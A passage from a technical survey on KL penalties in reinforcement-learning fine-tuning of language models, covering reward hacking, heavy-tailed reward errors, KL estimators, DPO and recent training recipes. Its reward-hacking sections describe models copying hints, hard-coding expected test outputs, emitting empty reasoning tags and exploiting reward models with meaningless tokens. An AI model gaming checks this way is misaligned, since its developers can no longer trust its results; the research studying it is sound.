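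Besides changing the direction of the divergence, the method removes the penalty from hard prompts and rehearses only correct answers, so the results don't show which change helped. Other evidence suggests that changing the direction alone is not enough. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary forward-KL penalty failed to preserve variety, and Huang and colleagues saw accuracy collapse in runs with a Jensen-Shannon penalty. Rehearsal may matter more, since it keeps reinforcing a saved answer even when the policy has stopped producing it.

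A simpler option is to keep reverse KL and raise β. d'Aliberti and colleagues added a KL penalty to Dr. GRPO and trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. The table compares the strongest penalty with replay on PantryPlan, a planning task with ingredients, and MathIR, algebra problems in which different steps count as different solutions. With neither the penalty nor replay, the chance that two correct responses differed was zero on both tasks.

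| Task and method | Chance that two correct responses differ | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, KL penalty with β = 0.3 | 93% | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan, replay | 56% | 79.7% |
| MathIR, KL penalty with β = 0.3 | 10% | 20.7% |
| MathIR, replay | 4% | 81.6% |

On PantryPlan, the strong penalty preserved far more variety than replay did, and the model was slightly more accurate. On MathIR, the penalty preserved only a little more variety, and the model solved about a quarter as many problems as it did with replay.

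Much of the contrast comes from the reference model. Before training, two correct PantryPlan responses already differed 91% of the time, so staying close to the reference model preserved a wide range of good answers. A KL penalty can't add variety that the reference model lacks. On MathIR, a β large enough to preserve even a little variety also kept the policy from learning to solve most of the problems.

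## How does reward hacking get past the penalty?

Training that lets one correct answer crowd out another can also let a wrong answer crowd out both, if the checker accepts it. The KL penalty depends only on how likely a response is under the policy and the reference model, so a hack and a correct answer with the same probabilities get the same penalty. A hack can get past the penalty because the reference model already produces it, because rare errors in the reward are enormous, or because it requires only a small change to the policy.

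### Hacks the reference model already produces

Suppose the reference model solves a programming problem correctly 2% of the time. Another 1% of its programs are wrong but pass the tests, and the checker rejects the remaining 97%. The exponential tilt then gives:

| β | Correct | Accepted but wrong | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| no finite value | 2% | 1% | 0 nats |
| 0.29 | 33% | 17% | 1.08 nats |
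| 0.18 | 60% | 30% | 2.83 nats |
| 0, in the limit | 67% | 33% | 3.51 nats |

Hacks make up one third of the accepted programs in every row, because both kinds of program earn the same reward.

The filtered model in the last row is correct 67% of the time, up from 2% for the reference model, but a third of its responses are hacks, up from 1%. A policy that gave only correct programs, in the same relative proportions as the reference model, would have a KL of 3.91 nats. That is 0.4 nats more than the filtered model's KL, with no gain in reward, so the penalised objective is higher for the filtered model.

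The overall share of hacks can rise even if the ratio of hacks to correct responses stays fixed on each prompt. For example, the reference model might answer an easy prompt correctly half the time and never hack it, while on a hard prompt 0.1% of its responses are correct and 0.9% are hacks. Before tuning, hacks make up less than 2% of all accepted responses to the two prompts. The filtered model always passes on both, so hacks become 90% of its responses to the hard prompt and 45% overall. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) calculated the effect of exact filtering in a small test environment and found a rise of 5.7 percentage points from this cause.

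The ratio also changes if hacks score higher than correct answers. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, explains reward hacking this way, using the formula for relative probabilities under the tilt. If the hack in the programming example scored 0.1 higher than a correct program, a β of 0.05 would make it 3.7 times as common as correct programs instead of half as common.

### How training changes the share of hacks

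Real training can raise or lower the ratio that the tilt preserves. Moya and colleagues work out which will happen when a policy follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate, without a penalty. They sort responses into correct, hacked and rejected groups. For each group, they take the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises this logarithm fastest. Call these vectors C, H and N. If p is the current acceptance rate and q is the hacked share of accepted responses, then

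rate of change of log[q / (1 − q)] = p(1 − p) · [(H − C) · (C − N) + q · |H − C|²]

The hacked share grows exactly when the sum in square brackets is positive.

The formula comes from writing the gradient of the acceptance rate in two ways. The gradient equals p · [(1 − q)C + qH], because the accepted group consists of correct responses and hacks. It also equals −(1 − p)N, because acceptance rises by as much as rejection falls. Multiplying the first expression by 1 − p and the second by p, then adding them, gives p(1 − p) · [(C − N) + q(H − C)]. The log odds of a hack change at a rate equal to the dot product of this gradient with H − C.

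Moya and colleagues call the last term in the formula hack bias. It is never negative, and it grows with q because hacks that are already common contribute more to the update. The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. For example, training might teach a model to format its output neatly, which could help a program that prints the expected answers even more than one that computes them.

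True reward doesn't always fall when the hacked share grows. The probability of a correct response is p(1 − q), which falls only if the increase in the hacked share, q, outweighs the increase in the acceptance rate, p.

In the simplest case, each group contains one response with its own logit, as in the earlier account of lost variety. Whichever accepted answer starts out more probable increases its lead, whether or not it is correct. If 2% of responses are correct and 1% are hacks at the start, the equations predict that hacks will make up only 1.9% of responses when acceptance reaches 99%. If the starting probabilities are swapped, hacks will make up 97%.

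Moya and colleagues found a similar dependence on the starting point in simulations with shared parameters and an initial acceptance rate of two thirds. Correctness rose throughout when hacks began as 10% of accepted responses, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. Even with the starting share fixed at 30%, changing only the features of the *rejected* responses could make correctness fall early, fall late or keep rising.

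Another experiment trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table. The checker looked only at the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and errors elsewhere, so the model could hack the reward by copying the hint. Supervised training first taught the model to produce correct answers, hacks and answers the checker would reject. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of responses the checker accepted then rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

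These runs had no KL penalty, so they show the pressure towards hacks but don't test whether a penalty would counter it. The figures suggest that a weak one would do little. If the starting rates were the same on every prompt, the filtered model would be right 44% of the time at a KL of 0.36 nats. By the same grouping argument that limits the probability of rare events, the collapse requires a KL of at least 0.80 nats. With a β of 0.1, a policy that collapsed at this minimum KL would have a penalised score only 0.05 below the filtered model's.

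### Random errors and repeated errors

Other work suggests that checker errors need not be so harmful. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO with a checker that makes random mistakes. In this model, if the checker is more likely to accept a correct response than a wrong one, wrong answers die out and the errors only slow the process. If it is more likely to accept a wrong response, wrong answers take over. The researchers saw the same reversal when they added noise to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model writing Python programs.

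In the programming example, the checker accepts every correct program and about 1% of wrong ones. Given that difference of 99 percentage points, the random-error model predicts almost perfect learning, yet the filtered model hacks a third of the time. The random-error model doesn't apply here because it assumes that every wrong program has the same small chance of passing on each attempt. In the example, the same wrong programs pass every time, so the model being trained can learn to produce them.

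Li, Pandey and Chen show that it also matters how widely a checker repeats its mistakes. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Each problem had only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. The checker accepted the correct answer to each problem and one wrong answer, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

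Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted responses were wrong, averaged over problems. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average. That average is uncertain, since the median of the ten runs was 11% and one run reached 56%. But with a learning rate three times higher, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

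The difference arises because the problems share parameters. An update on a problem where the wrong answer passes tends to make that answer more likely on the other problems, while an update on a problem where it fails tends to make it less likely. Giving each problem its own parameters removed the effect. This matters for fixing checkers. Li, Pandey and Chen compared two patches that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points.

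### Why the checker's feedback can't separate hacks from correct answers

Moya and colleagues prove that no method of spotting and penalising hacks in the training record can be guaranteed to work if its only information about correctness comes from the checker.

Suppose a checker accepts a set of responses, some correct and some hacked. If the correct responses were the hacks and the hacks were correct, the checker would still give the same rewards, so training would produce the same samples, gradients and policies. Any method that labels a response from this training record alone would therefore give the same label in both cases and be wrong in one of them. No correction based on the record can always reduce hacks without reducing correct responses either, because an update that makes hacks less likely in one case makes correct responses less likely in the other.

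The KL penalty is a correction of this kind because it uses only the policy and the reference model. The proof doesn't imply that every penalty or monitor will fail on a real task. A person who reads a program may rule out the reversed labels because they know that printing a memorised answer is not a solution, but they can't learn this from the checker's score.

Moya and colleagues audited selected accepted responses to find out whether they were really correct. Their method estimates the direction that makes hacks more likely, removes the part that would also change acceptance, and steps in the opposite direction. On the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them, or about 72 responses per run.

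### Errors with heavy tails

So far the reward has been 0 or 1, but learned reward models can give scores of any size. If their rare errors are large enough, a policy can get a very high proxy reward while staying almost identical to the reference model.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for rewards with heavy tails. A reward has a heavy upper tail if the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Formally, exp(s · x) · P(reward > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive s. Power laws have heavy tails, while Gaussian and exponential distributions have light ones.

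For the proof, set the reference model's average reward to zero and let pₓ be its probability of scoring above x. To gain a reward of c, construct a policy that scores above x with probability c/x. Within the groups above and below x, the policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities. The high scores contribute at least c to the average, since they are all above x, and for large x the remaining scores contribute almost nothing. The policy's KL is the two-outcome KL between c/x and pₓ, which is at most

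(c/x) · log(1/pₓ)

With a heavy tail, log(1/pₓ) grows more slowly than x, so this limit approaches zero as x increases. The argument works for any c, however large. For a gain of about 10 or more, the numbers are:

| Score x | How often the policy exceeds x | KL if pₓ = 1/x³ | KL if pₓ = exp(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.67 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 nats | 9.99 nats |
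| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.00 nats |

The KL divergence required stays near 10 nats with an exponential tail but is negligible with a power-law tail. If the extreme scores are errors, the policy's true reward hardly changes, because the policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For a reward with a power-law tail, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every β, so the exponential tilt doesn't exist and the penalised score has no upper limit.

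The theorem shows that these policies exist but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both reward and KL would keep growing under an ordinary penalty. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL, because a policy that has reached the cap can still raise its proxy reward by making a rare hack more extreme and using less of the allowed KL to improve its other responses.

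### When true reward still grows

The result is better when errors have light tails and are independent of quality. Suppose the proxy reward is V + X, where V is the true reward and X is an independent error. The tilt's factor splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so V's distribution changes exactly as it would if V were the whole reward. The error increases the KL divergence but doesn't lower true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that when V and X both have light tails and V has no upper limit, average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

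Heavy-tailed errors are a problem for strong selection in general, not only for KL. If a developer keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, heavy-tailed errors bring average true reward back to the reference model's level as the threshold rises, because an extreme proxy reward almost always comes from an extreme error. With independent errors whose tails are light enough, average true reward keeps rising.

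Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems not to hold in practice. For example, it fails if a reward model overrates long answers and padding makes answers worse. So light tails alone don't rule out the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly Gaussian, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

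Ordinary samples provide little information about the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one they found was extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward. The scheme in the proof requires a response with both a huge score and a reference probability that isn't too small, and this one had neither.

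These tests used models that are small by current standards, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also say that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They study what a developer could do if the tails were heavy, and propose limiting the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight than KL to responses that have become many times more likely. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average probability ratio under the policy, and is closely related to the chi-squared divergence.

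In the power-law example, the policy that scores above 1,000 once in a hundred responses has a KL of 0.15 nats but an order-2 Rényi divergence of 11.5 nats. Moving the threshold to 1,000,000 lowers the KL but raises the Rényi divergence to 18.4 nats, so a penalty based on the Rényi divergence would not shrink.

The general bound applies to rewards whose tail probability is at most 2 · exp(−(x/k)^θ), where k sets the scale and a θ below 1 allows a heavy tail. For a Rényi divergence of D, the gain in reward is at most on the order of (D + constant)^(1/θ). The bound limits the gain at a fixed D, but it is above zero even when D is zero, so it is too loose to describe small changes.

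To test the idea, the researchers made rewards heavy-tailed by raising scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while preserving their signs, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them. This keeps the ranking of responses but turns a score of 2 into 256 at the eighth power. With a KL penalty, scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, whereas with Rényi penalties they generally rose and levelled off.

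In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues produced heavy-tailed rewards by letting the policy exploit a reward model. The policy's tokens went directly into the reward model, without the prompt, and training could find meaningless sequences with abnormally high scores. With the KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while a separate reward model's scores eventually fell. With the Rényi penalties, the two rose together and then levelled off. The experiment shows that optimisation can uncover heavy tails that ordinary samples miss, although this setup gives the policy more freedom than usual training does because it bypasses normal text.

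### Hacks that cost few nats

A hack doesn't need an extreme reward to get past the penalty if it adds little KL. As with the reply that always opens with "Sure", the KL from always using a shortcut depends on how rare the shortcut is under the reference model, not on the length of the response. If the shortcut appears in one of every 1,000 reference responses, always using it adds 6.9 nats, so with β at 0.01 the penalty subtracts 0.07 from a reward of 1.

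In code, for example, the only step with a large penalty may be the decision to check for the test's input and return the expected output. Once the program has begun that way, the reference model may assign high probability to the rest. Very short responses, such as silence in the teacher experiment, can also have a small penalty because they contain few tokens on which the two models can differ.

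If β is large enough, the penalty for adopting a rare hack outweighs the reward gained. But the threshold is the same for an equally rare correct solution, so a β high enough to block the hack also keeps the model from learning that solution.

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows how easily a model can meet a formal requirement. The format required a reasoning section before the answer, and some responses left that section empty. After the researchers added a reward for length, some responses earned it by repeating the section tags without adding useful reasoning.

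Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied the effect of adding a second reward to correctness. In one experiment, they also rewarded answers shorter than 200 tokens. Short correct solutions existed, but Qwen3-1.7B learned to give a bare guess of about nine tokens. Its pass@4 was 13.8%, compared with 48.1% after training on correctness alone. When the second reward was for a negative final answer, almost every answer became negative and pass@4 fell to 2.6%. When it was for programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, 98% of programs exited immediately and none of the problems were solved.

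The researchers call such a response an invented mode, meaning a kind of output that the original model almost never gives but that comes to dominate after training. Reducing the weight of the second reward delayed this but did not reliably prevent it. With the negative-answer reward, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually failed for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, although 0.1 worked for a 4-billion-parameter one.

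Giving the brevity reward a small weight may not help, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, only the brevity reward varies, and the division cancels its weight. Counting brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. The 4-billion-parameter model then reached a pass@4 of 58.1%, compared with 22.0% when the two rewards were simply added, and its responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

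Li, Woo and colleagues also measured how far each reward moves a model when used alone. On mathematics, the second rewards produced 2.8 to 23 times as much reverse KL *per token* as correctness did, which makes the invented modes easy to detect. The total per response can still be lower. A nine-token guess with 23 times the KL per token has a smaller total KL than a 300-token solution. These comparisons vary the rewards, not β, but they show how a penalty on the whole response could be smaller for the hack than for learning to solve the problem.

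### Experiments that vary β

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the penalty most directly. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to get high scores from a judge based on Qwen3-14B that rated responses without reasoning first. They ran the training once with no penalty and four times with a penalty coefficient β between 0.001 and 0.1. A stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, found similar reward hacking in all five policies. The researchers note that this agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty brought no measurable gain in gold reward.

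In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), by contrast, a policy trained against an ordinary reward model performed much better with a KL penalty than without one. The researchers then fine-tuned the reward model to give cautious scores to responses it might otherwise overrate, after which the policy performed better without the penalty. The penalty had apparently been compensating for overestimated scores, and it reduced performance once the reward model stopped producing them.

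A fixed β may also be too restrictive late in training. In experiments with human-preference rewards, Ackermann and colleagues divided β by the current training round number, so the penalty weakened over time. This gave notably better results than keeping β constant.

In the multiplication experiment, Li, Pandey and Chen found that the penalty pulled the ratio of hacks to correct answers back towards the original model's, as expected from the tilt. This should help when training would otherwise amplify a hack, but it preserves hacks that training would have suppressed. At a β of 0.3, accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 97.8% without the penalty.

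The penalty can also stabilise training without addressing the hack. In the visual-spatial study, training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. At that β, even a hack with a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference model would lose only 0.002 in reward. The researchers changed the reward to address the empty reasoning sections.

### Which hacks matter most?

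On present evidence, the hacks that matter most are those the reference model already produces occasionally. On-policy training samples them often enough to reinforce them, and the KL penalty for them is small. Many short or simple hacks are dangerous because their simplicity makes the reference model more likely to produce them.

Heavy tails are a weaker explanation for the hacking observed so far. Rewards from a checker that gives only 0 or 1 can't have heavy tails, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested showed no clear sign of them. Developers can also prevent unlimited scores by restricting rewards to a fixed range, but no change that simple removes hacks that earn the same reward as correct answers.

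There is still little direct evidence on β, and the clearest demonstrations of hacks taking over used small models or artificial flaws. But the objective preserves the ratio of wrong to correct answers among responses the checker accepts, at any scale. A developer can estimate this ratio before training by auditing the reference model's accepted responses, especially on hard prompts where correct answers are rare. If a third of those responses are wrong, a perfectly optimised policy will keep that proportion at every β.

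## How is the penalty applied in practice, and what happens without it?

The exponential tilt is the optimum of an objective that nobody can calculate exactly for a real language model. Developers estimate the KL divergence from samples, and how they use the estimate in training can change or remove the penalty's effect. One popular method never samples from the policy, and many recent recipes for reasoning models have no penalty.

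### Estimating KL from samples

In 2020 John Schulman described three estimators, now called k1, k2 and k3. Each starts from a response sampled from the policy and uses the ratio of its two probabilities, ρ = π₀(y)/π(y):

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ · (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Here are their values in the earlier example, where tuning made the policy flatter half the time:

| Response | Policy | ρ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
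|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.25 | 2.8 | −1.03 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Hedged | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattering | 0.50 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Average over the policy's responses | | | 0.89 | 1.46 | 0.89 |

On average, k1 and k3 both equal the true divergence of 0.89 nats, while k2 is too high. A single sample of k3 is less noisy than one of k1, with a standard deviation of 0.58 nats compared with 1.45. This is because k3 adds ρ − 1 to k1, and this term averages zero and is high when k1 is low, so it cancels some of the noise.

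The advantage of k3 depends on the two models being fairly similar. If the reference model gives a response 50% of the time and the policy gives it 1% of the time, k3 is 45 for that response and k1 is −3.9. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns that the variance of k3 can be infinite.

### Why the right average can give the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, not only its value. A change to the policy affects the average of an estimator k in two ways. It changes the value of k for each response, and it changes how often each response appears:

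gradient of average k = average of [gradient of k] + average of [k · gradient of log π(y)]

Developers usually implement only one of these terms. Putting k in the loss gives the first term, because the software differentiates k but not the sampling. Subtracting k from the reward as a fixed number gives the second. InstructGPT subtracts k1 from the reward, whereas GRPO puts k3 in the loss.

For k1, the first term averages zero because the policy's probabilities sum to 1. k1 therefore gives the correct gradient in the reward but adds only noise in the loss. Liu and colleagues also proved that k2 in the loss has the same gradient as k1 in the reward, so k2 gives the correct gradient there even though its average is wrong. k3 has the correct average but gives the wrong gradient in both the reward and the loss.

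*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested k1 and k3 in both places by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. The table lists the results alongside the push each version gives the logits in the three-answer example. A positive number means the penalty makes the answer more likely.

| Version | Plain | Hedged | Flattering | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
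| k1 in the reward | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.70 | Stable |
| k2 in the loss | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.70 | Not tested |
| k3 in the loss | +0.45 | 0 | −0.45 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | +0.03 | +0.22 | −0.25 | Partial or complete collapse |

A likely reason for the collapse in the last row is that k3 is positive for answers that have become too rare as well as too common. When k3 is in the reward, an answer that has fallen from 50% to 1% gets a penalty of 45β, which makes it rarer still.

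Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward produced better models than k3 in the loss. With β at 0.05, its average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama.

The k3 loss is stable because its gradient at each token is that of a *forward* KL penalty, as Shah and colleagues show. But the optimum under forward KL differs from the tilt, most of all for rare responses. Suppose the earlier one-in-a-billion answer, the only one to earn a reward, is a single token. At a β of 0.1, its probability is 0.002% under the tilt but about 90% at the forward-KL optimum. A rare hack would become more likely in the same way. The limits on rare events that follow from β and the reverse-KL objective therefore don't apply to a run that uses the k3 loss.

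### Later tokens and group normalisation

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses another gap in the k3 loss. The loss penalises each token for its own log ratio but not for its effect on the KL of later tokens. Suppose one opening word leads to text on which the two models agree, and another leads to text on which they differ by 5 nats. The gradient of the whole response's KL discourages the second word, but the k3 loss doesn't.

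Moving the penalty into the reward creates a different problem in GRPO. If every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their KL terms, so dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels β. Yao and colleagues instead calculate GRPO's usual score from the checker's reward alone, then subtract β times the sum of the log ratios from the current token to the end of the response. Compared with the usual loss, this raised pass@16 and kept the policy closer to the reference model in their main test with a large model.

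Their warning doesn't contradict the success of k1 in the reward, because Shah and colleagues used algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation.

A penalty summed over tokens also favours changes that affect few tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training without known answers, which rewards responses that agree with the majority. The policy can get this reward by making its final answers uniform while leaving its reasoning almost unchanged, so the k3 penalty applies mainly to the few answer tokens.

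### DPO and its implicit constraint

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, needs neither a separate reward model nor samples from the policy. It starts from the formula for the reward in terms of the tilt:

r(y) = β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β · log Z

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so log Z cancels:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · {log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − log[π(y′)/π₀(y′)]}))

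DPO trains the policy to maximize the probability of the labelled preferences under this formula. If the comparisons covered every response and the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, the best fit would be the tilt for the true reward, with the KL that β implies.

Real datasets cover a tiny share of the possible responses, and the loss depends only on the probabilities the policy gives to the responses in the dataset. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses. The data compare the first two responses twice, and each wins once. Any policy that multiplies the reference probabilities of these two by the same factor minimises the loss, even if it puts nearly all its probability on the third. If the reference model gives the third response one time in 1,000, a policy that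 nearly always gives it has a KL of almost 6.9 nats, yet it can minimise the loss at any value of β.

The loss can also lack a finite optimum. When one response wins every comparison with another, the loss keeps falling as the losing response's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. A variant called IPO addresses this by training toward a fixed gap between the two responses' log ratios.

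In DPO, β sets how strongly the policy should respond to a given preference, but does not limit how far it can move from the reference model. But Rafailov and colleagues found that β affected the final KL. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries.

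As KL grew, the win rate rose and then fell, much as gold reward did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The runs with the weakest constraints peaked after a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was the least affected method. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL fitted them about as well.

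The cause differs from that in ordinary RLHF because DPO has no separate reward model whose errors could distort the policy. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data, while the probability of both the preferred and the rejected sequence fell. Lambert describes a later remedy that adds a supervised loss on the preferred response to keep its probability high.

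*How to train your model organism* (2026) casts doubt on the idea that DPO preserves a model's abilities mainly because of its implicit KL constraint. The paper compares ways to give a model a deliberate bias, for safety research, without damaging its other knowledge. DPO did this better than supervised fine-tuning. Adding a reverse-KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 to supervised fine-tuning changed knowledge scores by no more than 0.015 for any of three biases, which was within the noise. The penalty did make the bias easier to install, with successes rising from 1 to 3 out of 12 attempts for an age bias and from 1 to 3 out of 6 for a race bias.

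### Recipes that drop the penalty

Few developers still adjust β during training to reach a target KL, as Ziegler and colleagues did. According to Lambert, they now mostly use a small fixed β or leave the penalty out, especially with verifiable rewards. The checker that assigns these rewards is much harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model. Leaving the penalty out also avoids running a reference model on every response. DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two widely used variants of GRPO from 2025, have no KL penalty in their standard forms.

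The 2026 recipes continue this trend:

| Recipe | Treatment of the penalty | Reason or reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Removed in reinforcement learning for reasoning | Faster improvement |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | No penalty and no reference model | – |
| Tmax | β = 0 after trials with a small penalty | The penalty made collapses milder but lowered reward |
| Terminal-RSI | No KL term in a clipped PPO objective | – |

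The information on Kimi and the Tmax trials comes from Lambert, who worked on Tmax. *Tmax* (2026) trains agents that use the command line, and its 9-billion-parameter model scored 33% on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. *Terminal-RSI* (2026) is a later recipe for the same kind of agent.

In *CARE-RFT* (2026), training without the reverse KL penalty brought larger gains on mathematics than training with it, but was worse at preserving the model's factual accuracy and calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches how often it is right.

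*GLM-5* (2026) omits the KL penalty during reinforcement learning and deals with lost skills in a separate stage at the end. The final models from earlier stages serve as teachers. The new model writes responses to prompts from each teacher's training data, and the training signal for each token is log[teacher's probability / new model's probability]. This is −k1 with a teacher in place of the reference model, so the last stage minimises the reverse KL between the new model and its teachers.

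Training can also become unstable, particularly for agents. An episode can take many minutes, so separate machines generate responses with a slightly old copy of the policy, called the sampler. Their software may also calculate slightly different probabilities from the training software, even with identical weights. Lambert reports that this gap has become the main source of instability in agent training. In the Tmax experiments, there was no instability when episodes had fewer than 5 turns, and it grew once they had more than 10.

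Developers have begun to limit the policy's distance from the sampler instead of from the original model. The GLM-5 recipe ignores any token whose probabilities in the training and sampling software differ by more than a factor of two. Zhang keeps a KL penalty but uses the sampler as the reference model. These limits make each update more reliable, but they don't limit the policy's total distance from the original model, because the sampler is updated along with the policy.

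The older kind of penalty can still help here. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles with samplers that lagged well behind the policy. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a penalty with a β of 0.005 stabilised it, using either the k1 estimator in the reward or the k3 estimator in the loss.

### Why on-policy training stays fairly close anyway

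Even with β at zero, reinforcement learning often changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They taught each task both by supervised fine-tuning and by GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task.

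With GRPO, scores on the older tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning they dropped, most sharply for mathematics.

To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers used a small network that they could train to completion. They first trained it to recognise digits and items of clothing. They then fine-tuned it to classify digits as even or odd, accepting any digit of the right parity as a correct answer, and measured how well it still recognised clothing. In this toy setting, forward KL from the original network to the tuned one, measured on the *new* task, accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Reverse KL had an R² of 0.93, and measures of how much the weights had changed had an R² of at most 0.58. For the language models, the R² for forward KL was 0.71.

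Two further tests suggest that forgetting depends on the distribution the model learns rather than on the algorithm. In the digit task, the researchers calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the least KL from the original network. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network tuned by reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning.

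Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning uses the model's own samples and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. The two that used the model's own samples stayed closer to the starting model in KL divergence and forgot less, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

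The three-answer example from the discussion of lost variety shows why. The policy starts with a 10% probability of giving one correct answer, 5% of giving another and 85% of giving a wrong one. Any policy that is right 99% of the time must have a KL of at least 1.82 nats from this starting policy. Unpenalised gradient training reaches that accuracy at 2.08 nats, because it mostly strengthens the correct answer the policy already preferred. Training on demonstrations that always give the 5% answer would pull the policy towards a KL of 3.0 nats.

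Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest policy that always earns the reward. The proof treats training as alternating between filtering the policy's responses and fitting the policy to those that remain. It also assumes a convex policy class, which neural networks generally don't form. The theorem therefore explains why training tends to stay close, but it doesn't predict where a real run will end. Even in the three-answer example, where the policy can represent any distribution, ordinary gradient steps end somewhat further away than necessary.

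Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a simpler model in which every output belongs to either an old behaviour, with probability w, or a new one. Supervised training on new data alone minimises a forward KL that includes the term log[1/(1 − w)]. This term is smallest when w is zero, so the old behaviour disappears even if the model could represent both perfectly. If old examples made up 20% of the data, w would stay at 20%.

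Reverse KL does better in their analysis only because its target already contains the old behaviour. If the target keeps that behaviour at 30%, the divergence is smallest when the model's weight on it, w, is also 30%. Learning from the model's own samples isn't enough by itself to preserve the old behaviour. TTT-Discover, which they also analyse, learns this way, but it can move all its probability to whichever behaviour gets more reward if its KL penalty is too weak.

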